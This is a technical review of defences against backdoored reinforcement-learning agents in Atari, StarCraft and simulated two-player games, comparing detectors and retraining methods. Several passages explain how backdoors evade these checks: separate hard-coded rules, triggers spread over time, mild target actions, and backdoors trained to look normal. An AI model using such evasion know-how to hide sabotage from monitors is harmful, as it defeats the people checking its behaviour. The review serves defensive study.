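|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 → 465.2 | 33.1 → 517.8 | 1.18 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 → 775.1 | 114.1 → 783.2 | 1.10 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 → 1,672.8 | 141.2 → 1,656.1 | 1.00 |
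| Pong | 16.9 → 18.5 | 2.1 → 18.2 | 1.09 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% → 51.0% | 18.3% → 47.8% | 0.97 |
| Sumo (humans) | 33.0% → 33.3% | 15.9% → 36.6% | 1.21 |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% → 49.4% | 18.8% → 49.7% | 0.99 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 99.1% → 98.5% | 21.9% → 96.9% | 0.97 |
| StarCraft, COMA | 95.1% → 95.3% | 35.7% → 94.2% | 0.98 |

BehaviorGuard recovered nearly all the lost performance in every task and did almost no harm in clean play. Its poisoned Breakout score is far above the 309.0 listed for direct retraining and the 220.7 for Provable Defense, though both of those figures appear to be converted from older papers.

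These results are surprisingly good for a method that takes up to half its actions from a timetable. In Breakout, the guarded policy scored 52.6 points more with the trigger than without it, a gap roughly ten times the standard error. Against the untargeted attack in Pong, it scored 20.0 out of a possible 21, while the unguarded policy scored only 16.9 even without the trigger.

One possible explanation is that the test games all began in nearly the same way. An Atari game repeats exactly if it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs, so step 300 of one game can closely resemble step 300 of another. The timetable would then contain useful moves, but it would help much less in a task with varied starting positions. The guard also plays the policy's most likely action instead of sampling one, which may raise the score a little. That can't be the main cause of the recovery, because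 setting the replacement probability to 0 left most of the damage in place.

The two-player results are even harder to explain. A simulated humanoid has to adjust 17 joint movements to its current posture, and movements recorded at the same moment of another match would normally make it fall. The published drift score also requires a finite list of actions, but the actions in these games are continuous. Yu and colleagues describe the games as a continuous-action test, yet their conclusion lists continuous actions as future work. These three results deserve less weight than the Atari results until another group reproduces them.

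The method was not very sensitive to its settings. Moving the tail cut-off between the 95th and 99.5th percentiles changed the poisoned Atari scores by at most about 5%. However, the main results use whichever of the four tested cut-offs scored highest in each game, so they slightly overstate the method's performance. In Space Invaders, a larger patch modestly reduced the recovery rate, from 1.10 at 3×3 to 0.89 at 5×5.

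### Attacks that hide the reward or spread out the trigger

BehaviorGuard uses neither rewards nor a reconstructed trigger, so it should have an advantage over BIRD and SHINE when an attacker hides one or the other. Yu and colleagues tested this with three more attacks and averaged the recovery rates over several tasks:

| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual attacks | 0.883 | 1.074 | 1.054 |
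| Rewards within the normal range | 0.641 | 0.722 | 1.090 |
| Trigger spread over time, single agent | 0.737 | 0.875 | 0.981 |
| Trigger spread over time, cooperative team | 0.817 | 0.840 | 0.953 |

Rathbun and colleagues' reward-constrained attack removes the inflated value estimates that BIRD's search relies on. Their later attack, which does not change the rewards, has worked on a physical robot.

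It is less obvious why the reward-constrained attack hurts SHINE, which analyses lost games rather than training rewards. The attack may force an action that does little immediate harm. In Rathbun and colleagues' Breakout tests, the target action was to do nothing, which a player can often do safely for several steps. If Yu and colleagues used a similarly mild action, the triggered steps would predict failure poorly, and SHINE would have trouble finding them.

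In the single-agent sequential attack, a patch moves through the four corners of the screen over four steps, and the policy misbehaves afterwards. This violates two of SHINE's assumptions: that the trigger stays in one place, and that it is visible when the agent makes its bad move. BIRD can move its restored trigger from state to state, but it searches for a change to one observation that raises the value estimate, and no single frame contains the whole sequence.

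The damage to both methods was moderate, possibly because the standard Atari input stacks the last four frames, so all four patches could appear together in one observation just after the fourth step. A sequence longer than the stack would be a harder test.

In the cooperative version, the trigger is a sequence of actions by several agents, and it also depends on their positions and timing. For cooperative teams, BIRD and SHINE both rely on the trigger being a small pattern added to the agents' observations, but this attack adds nothing to them. BehaviorGuard still works because the backdoor has to change the victim's action probabilities to do harm.

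The contrast with the usual attacks is probably smaller than it looks in the table. SHINE's average of 1.074 is based mostly on what appear to be rescaled older scores, while the lower figures come from Yu and colleagues' own runs. Part of the drop from 1.074 to 0.722 may therefore reflect how well they got SHINE to work rather than how difficult the attack was. The comparison within each of the last three rows doesn't have this problem, and BehaviorGuard leads in all three.

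### Thirty-five minutes against several hours

BehaviorGuard took 35 minutes in total, compared with 1.32 hours for BIRD and 6.75 hours for SHINE. Collecting clean statistics from 1,000 episodes took 18.8 minutes, and playing another 1,000 with the guard switched on took 16.2 minutes.

The totals for BIRD and SHINE leave out the time spent playing. Adding the time for the same 1,000 episodes raises them to 1.56 and 6.98 hours, so BehaviorGuard's advantage is slightly larger than the published comparison indicates.

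That advantage shrinks with use, because the guard slows play by about 18%, whereas a retrained policy runs at its original speed. At the measured rates, BIRD's total computing time would fall below BehaviorGuard's after about 25,000 episodes, and SHINE's would after about 147,000. A defender who needs protection immediately, or who can't retrain, would still prefer the guard. For an agent that will play for years, retraining takes less computing time overall if it works.

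### PolicyGuard: how unfamiliar is this step?

PolicyGuard needs even less access to the policy than BehaviorGuard does. It uses only the observations and the actions the agent chose, so it can monitor an agent whose action probabilities are hidden.

The defender first records 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each in a clean environment, then fits the kind of model that SHINE takes from *EDGE*. This model summarises the episode up to each step and uses a Gaussian process to predict the final reward from these summaries. PolicyGuard uses the posterior variance, which measures the uncertainty of the prediction, instead of the predicted reward.

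The variance is low near familiar examples and high far from them. To save computation, the model summarises its training data with a set of reference points. For a step x, the variance is

U(x) = 1 − kᵀK⁻¹k + kᵀK⁻¹ΣK⁻¹k.

The vector k lists the similarity between x and each reference point, K holds the similarities among the reference points, and Σ is the remaining uncertainty at those points. Two summaries a distance d apart have a similarity of exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly similarity decreases with distance.

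With ℓ = 1 and a single reference point that has no remaining uncertainty, a step at distance 0.5 has a similarity of 0.88 and a variance of 1 − 0.88² = 0.22. A step at distance 2 has a similarity of only 0.14 and a variance of 0.98. If a trigger makes the agent do something it never did in the clean episodes, the summary should land far from the reference points and the variance should rise.

The model takes complete episodes as input, but an alarm is useful only if it comes before the episode ends. PolicyGuard therefore joins the steps seen so far to the endings of recorded clean episodes, computes the variance of the current step in each combination, and averages the middle half of the results. It worked best with more than 64 of these endings.

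Guo and Huang also offer a proof that triggered steps have a higher expected variance. It assumes that triggered steps lie farther from the reference points than clean ones do, which is most of what needs proving. Even then, the conclusion does not always follow, so support for PolicyGuard has to come from its experiments. For example, with ℓ = 1 and two reference points 0.46 apart, a step 0.67 from both has a variance of 0.33, while a step farther from both, at distances of 0.69 and 1.09, has a variance of only 0.25.

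### Detection with learned and hard-coded backdoors

The experiments cover three Atari games and four two-player games. They include ordinary learned backdoors and backdoors written as a separate rule beside the network. Such a rule hands control to a second, failing policy when it recognises the trigger, and otherwise lets the clean network play. These are the average AUROC scores, where 0.5 means guessing:

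| Method | Atari, learned | Atari, separate rule | Two-player, learned | Two-player, separate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (black-box version for the rule) | 0.714 | 0.500 | – | – |
| STRIP | 0.900 | 0.482 | – | – |
| SCALE-UP | 0.841 | 0.476 | – | – |
| PolicyCleanse | – | – | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.878 |

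SCALE-UP is a classifier defence that checks whether the output stays the same as pixel values are scaled up.

PolicyGuard was the best method in both kinds of game when the backdoor was a separate rule, and in the two-player games when the backdoor was learned. The one exception was Run to Goal with ants, where it scored 0.766 on learned backdoors, slightly below SHINE's 0.781. SHINE had the advantage of using the whole episode before scoring any step.

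STRIP and SCALE-UP probably fail against the separate rule because the rule can require an exact match. A network that has learned a trigger usually responds to altered versions of it too, and both methods test for this response. If the rule checks for particular pixel values, blending in another screen or brightening the image stops the rule from firing, and the agent then behaves like a clean one. PolicyGuard and SHINE examine the agent's behaviour instead of altering the input, and that behaviour is just as strange when a rule causes it.

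Guo and Huang did not test retraining, but it presumably can't remove such a rule, because the rule determines actions without using the network's weights. Retraining in a poisoned environment could do harm, because the training algorithm would penalize the network for failures that the rule caused. BIRD's reset would have no backdoor to remove from the network and might wipe neurons that the agent needs.

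A defender who has the weights can easily avoid the separate rule by copying them into a trusted program and leaving out the seller's code. The rule mainly threatens users who receive the agent as a sealed product or reach it over a network. BehaviorGuard might not help them, since it needs action probabilities. If it read these from the clean network while the rule was choosing the actions, they would look normal. Neither paper tests this combination or compares the two new methods directly.

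PolicyGuard also worked against the reward-constrained attack, with an AUROC of 0.843 in Pong and 0.864 in Breakout, almost the same as against TrojDRL. It caught 75% to 80% of the triggered steps and raised a false alarm on about 10% of clean ones. Guo and Huang suggest switching to a safe default action after an alarm, but an agent that did so every time would spend about a tenth of a clean game on default actions. Requiring several alarms in a row, as BehaviorGuard does, would reduce these interruptions. The two-player games leave some time for this, because a triggered agent needs at least ten bad steps to fail.

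### Baselines that stop being normal

Both methods depend on recordings that contain no trigger. Yu and colleagues allow the defender to use old logs, which is convenient but risky because those logs may contain the trigger. In the earlier Breakout example, if the trigger had been present in 5% of the logged steps, the standard deviations would have been larger, and the drift score of a triggered step would have fallen from 27.6 to about 9.3. If it had been present in slightly more steps, the 95th percentile would itself have been a triggered step's score, and many later triggered steps would not have exceeded it.

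BehaviorGuard's detection also depends on which policy's behaviour was recorded. Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoor shifts the action probabilities slightly even when no trigger is present. Detecting that shift requires statistics from a clean policy, which a user who has downloaded only the suspect policy does not have. Statistics from the suspect policy already include the shift, so with them BehaviorGuard can detect the backdoor only once the trigger appears.

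Normal behaviour can also change without a backdoor causing it. A Sumo player that meets an opponent with a new style will face unfamiliar positions and respond with unusual actions. BehaviorGuard might then replace half of a sound response with moves from old matches, which could make the agent lose. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that new opponents or an updated policy may require fresh statistics. PolicyGuard has a similar weakness. It tolerated small random changes to the observations, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the changes were larger. It was also tested only in simulators.

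An attacker may also train the backdoor to look normal. Guo and Huang tried this against PolicyGuard in two two-player games. The agent either failed to learn the backdoor or became noticeably worse in clean play, and in the second case PolicyGuard's uncertainty rose well above its normal level. In Breakout, a trigger designed to keep the uncertainty low reduced the AUROC only to 0.837. Yu and colleagues leave the corresponding test of BehaviorGuard to future work. Because BehaviorGuard's drift score ignores the state, a backdoor could evade it by choosing actions that are common overall but wrong at that moment.

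## Retraining without a trigger estimate in single-agent, cooperative and competitive tasks

BehaviorGuard and PolicyGuard leave the backdoor in the network, so they require continued monitoring. A user with the weights and some computing power can try a simpler repair by continuing to train the policy on the real reward. Papers often use "retraining" or "fine-tuning" for both clean fine-tuning, where the trigger never appears, and direct retraining, where it does. In published tests on the usual games, clean fine-tuning recovered almost none of the lost performance, while direct retraining recovered more than half of it in six out of eight tasks.

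### Training corrects the states it visits

Both procedures usually rely on a policy-gradient method such as PPO. These methods move the weights in the direction that raises the return fastest, which is

∇J = Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) A(s, a).

As in SHINE's objective, ρ(s) is how often the policy visits state s and A(s, a) is the advantage of action a. The term ∇π(a|s) is the change in the weights that makes action a more likely.

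Every term in the sum contains ρ(s). If the trigger never appears during training, ρ(s) is zero for every triggered state, so those states contribute nothing to the sum, however badly the policy performs in them.

Suppose a game has only two screens, one clean and one with the trigger patch. On both, moving left earns 1 point and moving right earns nothing. The policy has one adjustable number θ for each screen and moves left with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of the expected reward with respect to θ is then ρ × p(1 − p) for each screen:

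| | Clean screen | Triggered screen |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of moving left before training | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Slope in clean fine-tuning | 0.048 | 0 |
| Slope in direct retraining, trigger in 10% of steps | 0.043 | 0.005 |

Clean fine-tuning never changes the policy's behaviour on the triggered screen, while direct retraining changes it slowly. With a learning rate of 1, direct retraining takes about 250 updates to raise the chance of moving left from 0.05 to 0.5. Starting from 0.01, it would take about 1,080 updates, because a policy that rarely takes the better action gets little evidence that it is better.

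A real policy uses the same weights for all screens, so clean training can also change its behaviour on triggered ones. This effect is often weak because a weight's update is proportional to its input. For example, a weight that reads only a corner pixel that is always black never changes. Atari networks usually apply the same filters across the whole screen, so clean training has more effect on their behaviour on triggered screens. Even then, the reward does not favour changes that remove the backdoor.

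### Clean fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place

Chen and colleagues used clean fine-tuning as a baseline for BIRD, on the same five backdoored policies per task. The small gain in Breakout turned out to be typical:

| Task | Clean score, before → after | Poisoned score, before → after | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 → 317 | 8.0 → 10.6 | 0.01 |
| Space Invaders | 610 → 614 | 19 → 21 | 0.00 |
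| Qbert | 13,488 → 13,151 | 150 → 173 | 0.00 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 → 1,785 | 146 → 159 | 0.01 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 74.4% → 73.6% | 6.5% → 6.7% | 0.00 |
| StarCraft, COMA | 93.0% → 90.5% | 1.3% → 5.3% | 0.04 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52.8% → 53.5% | 16.5% → 18.4% | 0.05 |
| Sumo (humans) | 28.9% → 30.1% | 11.2% → 12.5% | 0.07 |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.7% → 50.6% | 22.5% → 21.5% | −0.04 |

Clean play stayed about as good as before, so the procedure does little harm. It just doesn't do the job.

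The five COMA teams averaged 5.3% with a standard deviation of 8.3 points, which would fit four teams that barely improved and one that reached about 20%. Clean training may therefore occasionally weaken a backdoor as a side effect, but a defender can't count on it.

Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their own two-player backdoors but did not completely remove them. Some weakening is plausible in these games even without an attacker, because an ordinary opponent sometimes stands almost still, perhaps after a fall, and the victim then trains on something close to the trigger. Ordinary Atari play produces nothing like a trigger that is a white patch in the corner of the screen. Any benefit from such accidental exposure was small in Chen and colleagues' tests, where the gains in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo were smaller than the spread among the unrepaired policies.

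### Longer fine-tuning on small control tasks

Clean fine-tuning had more effect when Ma and colleagues tested it on two simple control tasks in 2025, but it still fell short of removing the backdoors. In Acrobot, the policy swings the free end of a hanging chain above a set height by choosing one of three torques. In Pendulum, it swings a pendulum upright with a continuous torque. They fine-tuned backdoored policies for 1 million steps in Acrobot and 5 million in Pendulum, with ordinary training settings, and tracked how often the policy took the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appeared.

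This attack success rate fell gradually while clean play was almost unaffected, but the backdoor survived. The size of the remaining problem is hard to judge from the success rate alone, because even a clean Acrobot policy would choose the attacker's torque on some steps. A fair test would compare the rate with how often a clean policy makes that choice.

The networks have only 64 units per layer, so clean and triggered states share most of the weights, which may partly explain why clean training had any effect. Another possible reason is that some of the Acrobot triggers set one of the six observed numbers to a value that occurs in ordinary play, so clean training could visit states close to the triggered ones.

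Ma and colleagues also tried super-fine-tuning, a repair method for image classifiers that varies the learning rate throughout training. The attack success rate began to fall sooner than with ordinary fine-tuning but fell less overall. Clean performance dropped sharply and stayed low.

A classifier can recover from an oversized update because its training pictures stay the same, but a policy collects its own training data, so a bad update also produces bad data. In the two-screen example, one large step in the wrong direction could leave the policy moving left only 1% of the time on the clean screen. Getting back to 50% would take about 110 ordinary updates, even if the policy trained on that screen alone. In a game such as Acrobot, the weakened policy might also stop reaching the states it needs to relearn.

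Retraining may also be hindered by a loss of plasticity, which makes a network harder to change as training goes on. Ma and colleagues found it harder to plant a backdoor in a finished policy than in one that was still learning, and they attribute this to lost plasticity. If they are right, a finished policy should also be harder to repair. The evidence is weak, however, because most of the difference came from one task, Bipedal Walker. Across all six tasks, the average attack success rate was 0.87 for policies poisoned during their original training and 0.75 for those poisoned afterward. Without Bipedal Walker, the averages are 0.87 and 0.83.

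### Direct retraining in eight tasks

Yuan and colleagues tested direct retraining as a baseline for SHINE. They ran PPO in the operating environment without SHINE's limit on changes to clean behaviour.

| Task | Clean score, before → after | Poisoned score, before → after | Recovery rate | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.680 → 0.286 | −0.010 → 0.032 | 0.06 | 90% |
| Breakout | 22.33 → 21.82 | 16.40 → 20.37 | 0.67 | 11% |
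| Space Invaders | 685.3 → 723.2 | 108.3 → 639.0 | 0.92 | 0% |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 99.6% → 99.1% | 19.6% → 82.6% | 0.79 | 1% |
| StarCraft, COMA | 96.3% → 96.9% | 62.0% → 88.9% | 0.78 | 0% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.8% → 38.4% | 17.9% → 27.8% | 0.31 | 54% |
| Sumo (humans) | 29.3% → 23.5% | 10.4% → 23.6% | 0.70 | 31% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 52.0% → 51.0% | 16.2% → 37.6% | 0.60 | 4% |

The break-even share, calculated from the other columns, is the share of games played in the poisoned environment above which retraining raises the agent's average score. In You Shall Not Pass, for example, retraining lowers the score by 11.4 points in a clean game and raises it by 9.9 in a poisoned one, so it raises the average only if more than 11.4/(11.4 + 9.9), or 54%, of games are poisoned. A user might still accept retraining below that share, because an attacker may save the trigger for the games that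 matter most. Retraining is clearly worthwhile in Run to Goal and StarCraft, but in Pong it lowers the average score unless nearly every game is poisoned.

Neither group ran both clean fine-tuning and direct retraining on the same policies, and the poisoned environments differ because Chen and colleagues added the trigger to every state. These differences seem unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 0.00 against 0.79 for the QMIX teams. The policy-gradient formula explains it much better, because only direct retraining visits the triggered states.

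The average recovery rate is 0.79 for the two StarCraft teams, 0.55 for the three Atari games and 0.54 for the three two-player games. With so few tasks, these averages are weak evidence about the settings. The recovery rate is higher for Space Invaders than for either StarCraft team, and without Pong the Atari average would equal the StarCraft average.

In 2026, Yu and colleagues listed results for direct retraining on the same eight tasks, but most of their figures appear to be rescaled, like those for the older defences. Their recovery rates match the ones above to two decimal places in every task except Space Invaders, where theirs is 1.05. Most of the evidence on direct retraining in these games therefore comes from one set of experiments, with three repeats per task.

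### Why Pong went wrong

Pong combines two separate failures: the policy didn't learn to cope with the trigger, and it lost more than half its clean score.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop in clean performance to differences between the operating environment and the clean one. A more specific cause is that nothing kept the policy close to its original behaviour, since PPO limits the size of each update but not the total change. When they loosened SHINE's limit on this change in Pong, the clean score fell to 0.333, close to the 0.286 from direct retraining.

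The loose limit doesn't explain the poor poisoned score, which remained at 0.714 in that version of SHINE. The type of attack seems to matter. Against TrojDRL's untargeted attack, direct retraining in Pong reached 0.412 in the poisoned environment and 0.560 in the clean one. Under an untargeted trigger, the policy often tries a good move by chance and can learn from the result, but under a targeted trigger it hardly ever tries one, like the policy in the two-screen example that starts at 0.01. The comparison isn't exact, because the untargeted results don't include the unrepaired policy's score.

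The targeted attack can't fully explain the difference either, since the Space Invaders agent also faced one and recovered well. The timing of rewards may explain some of it. A shot in Space Invaders can earn points within a second or so, whereas Pong gives no reward until one side loses the rally. By then the agent has made many other moves, which makes it harder for the training algorithm to identify the mistake.

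The score in the operating environment rose slightly, from −0.010 to 0.032, so a defender with no clean environment would have seen the retraining as a weak success. They would have noticed the loss of clean skill only once the trigger stopped appearing.

### Why the StarCraft teams recovered

Both teams regained more than three-quarters of their lost wins, with almost no drop in clean play. One likely reason is that StarCraft gives rewards often. According to Fang and colleagues, a team earns reward whenever it damages an enemy, with a bonus for each kill and a larger one for winning the battle. A triggered agent that stops shooting therefore reduces its team's reward within a few steps, much sooner than a bad move in Pong does.

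All the agents share this reward. In MARNet, the attack used here, every agent on the team carries the backdoor and misbehaves as soon as it sees the trigger, so a fall in the team's reward correctly penalizes all of them. If only one agent had the backdoor, the same fall would also penalize its teammates for sound actions.

Which agents the defender retrains also matters. SHINE retrains every victim agent with the team's original algorithm, and direct retraining presumably did the same, although Yuan and colleagues describe it only as PPO. When a whole team retrains, its win rate can recover because each agent unlearns its response to the trigger, or because some agents learn to cover for others that still have it. A defender can't tell these apart from the win rate, but could check by showing the trigger to one agent at a time and comparing its actions with its usual ones.

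The battles were also easy. Before retraining, the QMIX team won 99.6% of its trigger-free games on the map 2s3z, which has five units a side, and the COMA team won 96.3% on 3m, which has three. A team that wins this easily can keep some of the backdoor behavior and still win, so the win rate may overstate how much of the backdoor retraining removed.

An easy map alone isn't enough for a team to recover. Chen and colleagues' COMA teams won 93.0% of their clean games, but after clean fine-tuning they won only 5.3% with the trigger present. The game was harder for their QMIX teams, which won 74.4% of their clean games. Neither paper tests direct retraining on those QMIX teams, so it is unclear whether its good results depend on an easy battle.

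### When one agent brings down the team

BLAST, the attack by Fang and colleagues, plants a backdoor in only one member of a team. They tested it on 3m, 2s3z and 8m, a larger map with a team of eight agents. The tests included QMIX and MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams whose agents share a value network during training.

| Map and algorithm | Team with no backdoor | One backdoored agent, no trigger | One backdoored agent, with trigger |
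|---|---|---|---|
| 3m, QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| 3m, MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% |
| 2s3z, QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% |
| 2s3z, MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% |
| 8m, QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% |
| 8m, MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |

Once triggered, the backdoored agent leaves the battle and moves around within sight of its teammates. Some of them follow it into bad positions, the rest can no longer concentrate their fire, and the enemy kills them all. Seven of the eight agents were healthy, yet the team lost even on maps that a clean team wins nearly every time. Healthy teammates therefore offer little protection unless they have trained for this situation.

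Direct retraining should be harder here than against MARNet. On 2s3z, one agent would lower the team reward, but all five would learn from the drop. The other four might change good behaviour, which would hurt clean play, or learn to ignore the backdoored agent, which would win games without removing the backdoor. COMA has some advantage because it estimates each agent's contribution to the result. The bad behaviour also continues for 20 to 40 steps after the trigger is complete, so many of the states that need correcting contain no visible trigger.

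A defender who knew which agent was at fault could freeze the others and retrain that agent alone. Fang and colleagues planted the backdoor this way, which shows that one agent's behaviour can change a great deal while its teammates stay fixed. The difficult part is finding the right agent. If trusted copies exist, the defender could replace one agent at a time with its trusted copy and see when the failures stop.

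The defence experiments in *BLAST* cover only detection, not retraining. Two of the detection methods come from work on image classifiers. Activation clustering divides a network's internal activity into two groups and checks whether one contains the poisoned samples, while spectral signatures look for samples with unusual internal features. Fang and colleagues tried both on a team in 8m with 28,000 clean samples and 950 poisoned ones, and neither method separated the two.

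The third method, BIRD's detection step, identified two of nine backdoored models, which covered three maps and three training algorithms. The experiment used a threshold based on the largest run of falling rewards in normal play instead of BIRD's usual one, so the result isn't a direct test of the published method. The paper attributes the misses to a delay between the trigger and the harm, which a test for an immediate drop in reward would not detect.

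Direct retraining doesn't depend on noticing the trigger, so the delay would not defeat it in the same way. It needs only enough games in which the sabotage happens. Yu and colleagues tested a similar attack but reported no figure for direct retraining.

### Does direct retraining fail in two-player games?

Yu and colleagues conclude that direct retraining partly works in single-agent and cooperative tasks but fails in all the competitive ones. Their figures show a less clear division. Retraining raised the triggered agent's win rate from 18.3% to 27.7% in You Shall Not Pass, where the unrepaired agent won 48.7% of games in clean play. It raised the rate from 18.8% to 37.4% in Run to Goal, and from 15.9% to 27.8% in Sumo, where the clean rate was 33.0%. The recovery rate in Sumo is 0.70, slightly higher than the 0.67 in Breakout, which they count as a partial success. Pong, a single-agent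 game, has the lowest recovery rate in the table, at 0.06.

The word "fails" makes more sense from the user's point of view. You Shall Not Pass has no ties, so an agent that wins 27.7% of its games when the trigger appears loses the other 72.3%. The agent's win rate without the trigger also fell from 48.7% to 37.3%, so the user would have a much weaker player even if the attacker never used the trigger again.

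Comparing the retrained agent's win rates with and without the trigger helps show whether retraining weakened the backdoor. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the gap between the two rates shrank from 31.9 to 10.6 percentage points in You Shall Not Pass and from 35.8 to 13.4 in Run to Goal. In Sumo the gap disappeared, with the retrained agent winning 23.5% of clean games and 23.6% of poisoned ones, but the agent had also become worse at the game. That decline accounts for part of the narrowing, because a weaker agent has fewer wins for the trigger to take away.

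Direct retraining weakens these backdoors, often substantially, but the repaired agent can still be a poor choice for deployment. SHINE's guided retraining did better, bringing win rates in all three games close to or above their original clean win rates.

The backdoor itself is one reason for the difficulty. TrojDRL's targeted trigger forces a single bad action that the policy can stop taking, but a triggered MuJoCo agent follows an entire policy for losing. Wang and colleagues trained that policy to lose as fast as possible, and most games with their victim ended within 60 to 70 steps. Correcting one movement rarely saves an agent that is already falling. If a humanoid must make ten correct movements in a row to stay upright, and makes each with probability 0.5, it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. Raising one of those probabilities to 0.9 improves this only to once in 569. The games give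 some reward for progress, which helps, but the agent has to improve many movements together before it starts winning.

The victim's memory also makes retraining harder. The victim keeps playing to lose after the trigger has ended, so retraining has to change how the network responds to its memory of the trigger in states where the current observations are ordinary.

The drop in clean win rate may come from the opponent used in retraining. An agent that trains against an opponent who keeps freezing could learn habits that fail against one who moves normally. That would fit the drop of only one point in Run to Goal, where an agent can mostly do the same thing against either opponent. The drop was larger in You Shall Not Pass (11.4 points) and Sumo (5.8 points), where blocking, dodging and wrestling depend much more on how the other player moves. A defender could test this by adding more games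 against ordinary opponents to the retraining and evaluating the agent against opponents it has never met.

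## Why an inaccurate trigger makes retraining fail

Direct retraining uses no information about the trigger, so even a rough reconstruction ought to be an improvement. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, it usually made the result worse. The backdoored QMIX team won 19.6% of its poisoned games before any repair and 82.6% after direct retraining. Retraining guided by Neural Cleanse's trigger raised the figure only to 23.8%, and FeatureRE's trigger raised it only to 33.2%. These are the scores in the poisoned environment for the five tasks where the older methods can run:

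| Task | Unrepaired | Direct retraining | Neural Cleanse's trigger | FeatureRE's trigger | SHINE's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −0.010 | 0.032 | −0.102 | 0.124 | 0.728 |
| Breakout | 16.40 | 20.37 | 11.50 | 15.36 | 28.63 |
| Space Invaders | 108.3 | 639.0 | 293.7 | 403.3 | 832.9 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 19.6% | 82.6% | 23.8% | 33.2% | 99.1% |
| StarCraft, COMA | 62.0% | 88.9% | 21.9% | 23.9% | 92.3% |

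Direct retraining worked better than retraining with Neural Cleanse's trigger in every task, and better than with FeatureRE's in every task but Pong, where direct retraining hardly worked. In Breakout and on the COMA team, retraining with either trigger left the policy worse than no repair. Direct retraining also beat Neural Cleanse against the untargeted attack in Pong, where the poisoned score was 0.210 with Neural Cleanse's trigger, 0.412 after direct retraining and 0.530 with SHINE's trigger. In the later Plan2Cleanse tests, a Neural Cleanse repair also cut the poisoned score in Breakout, from 16.25 to 6.45.

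The last three columns use the same retraining procedure and differ only in the trigger. Direct retraining differs in the trigger too, but it also drops SHINE's limit on how far the policy may move from its original behaviour. A poor trigger can do more harm with that limit than without it.

### How a wrong trigger can protect the backdoor

SHINE uses the reconstructed trigger only to sort states into triggered and clean, and its KL limit then restricts how much retraining can change the policy's behaviour in the states judged clean. If the reconstruction is wrong, triggered states don't resemble it and are judged clean. Retraining then has to preserve the attacker's action in the states it is meant to correct. Yuan and colleagues do not describe this failure, so it is an inference from their algorithm.

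A small calculation shows how tight the limit is. Suppose a triggered state has two possible actions, and the backdoored policy gives the right one a probability of 0.05. If retraining raises that to p, the KL divergence from the old policy is

0.05 log(0.05/p) + 0.95 log(0.95/(1 − p)).

If SHINE's limit of 0.01 applied to each state separately, p could rise only to about 0.09, and the policy would still take the attacker's action more than 90% of the time.

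The algorithm actually limits the average divergence over the clean set, so the divergence in a single state can exceed the limit. If one in ten states in that set is triggered and the policy does not change in the other nine, each triggered state can have a divergence of 0.1, and p can reach about 0.21. In practice, the policy would also change somewhat in the clean states, so the maximum p would be lower.

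With an accurate trigger, the clean set contains no triggered states, so this limit does not apply to those states, and the probability of the right action can keep rising from one round to the next. Direct retraining has no such limit either, so retraining with a wrong trigger could give worse results than retraining without one.

Longer retraining does not loosen the cap on mislabelled states, because SHINE's published algorithm compares the policy being retrained with the original, backdoored policy on clean states. SHINE's other limit covers all states and presumably restarts each round, so it would slow a repair but not block it.

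The QMIX result is harder to interpret than the Atari ones because it's unclear how the KL limit applies to agents that output scores instead of probabilities. If the limit didn't apply, the sorting would have no effect, and retraining with any trigger should have given a result close to the 82.6% from direct retraining. The team reached only 23.8%, because of either the limit or a different way of using the trigger.

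### Learning to ignore a pattern the attacker never uses

One such difference would be pasting the reconstructed trigger into the game. Yuan and colleagues' overview describes rebuilding the environment with the identified trigger, although their algorithm takes the operating environment as input. If the rebuilt environment contained only the reconstruction, a policy retrained on a wrong pattern would learn to play well with that pattern on screen, without ever being trained on the real one. Against the real trigger, this amounts to clean fine-tuning, which recovered almost nothing in the usual tests.

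BIRD does paste its trigger into the game, and this is the failure that led Chen and colleagues to add the neuron reset.

Evidence from image classifiers is mixed. *TABOR* (2019), which introduces a trigger-reconstruction method meant to improve on Neural Cleanse, includes a test with two different triggers for the same class. Each search recovered only one trigger. After the researchers trained a traffic-sign network to ignore that trigger, a new search with their method found the other, which implies that the second backdoor had survived.

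In the Neural Cleanse paper, Wang and colleagues got a better result from imperfect triggers. They repaired each network three times with the same brief training, adding the reconstructed trigger to some of the pictures, then the true trigger, then no trigger. The table gives the success rate of the true trigger afterwards:

| Network | Trained with reconstructed trigger | Trained with true trigger | Trained on clean pictures only |
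|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| Traffic signs | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 6.70% | 0.00% | 95.10% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 3.70% | 0.00% | 10.91% |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Retraining with a reconstruction instead of the true trigger made the result at most 6.7 percentage points worse. In the first four networks, the reconstruction was clearly responsible for removing the backdoor, since retraining on clean pictures alone left it almost intact. The two Trojan networks provide little evidence about how much the trigger's accuracy matters, because clean pictures alone worked nearly as well there.

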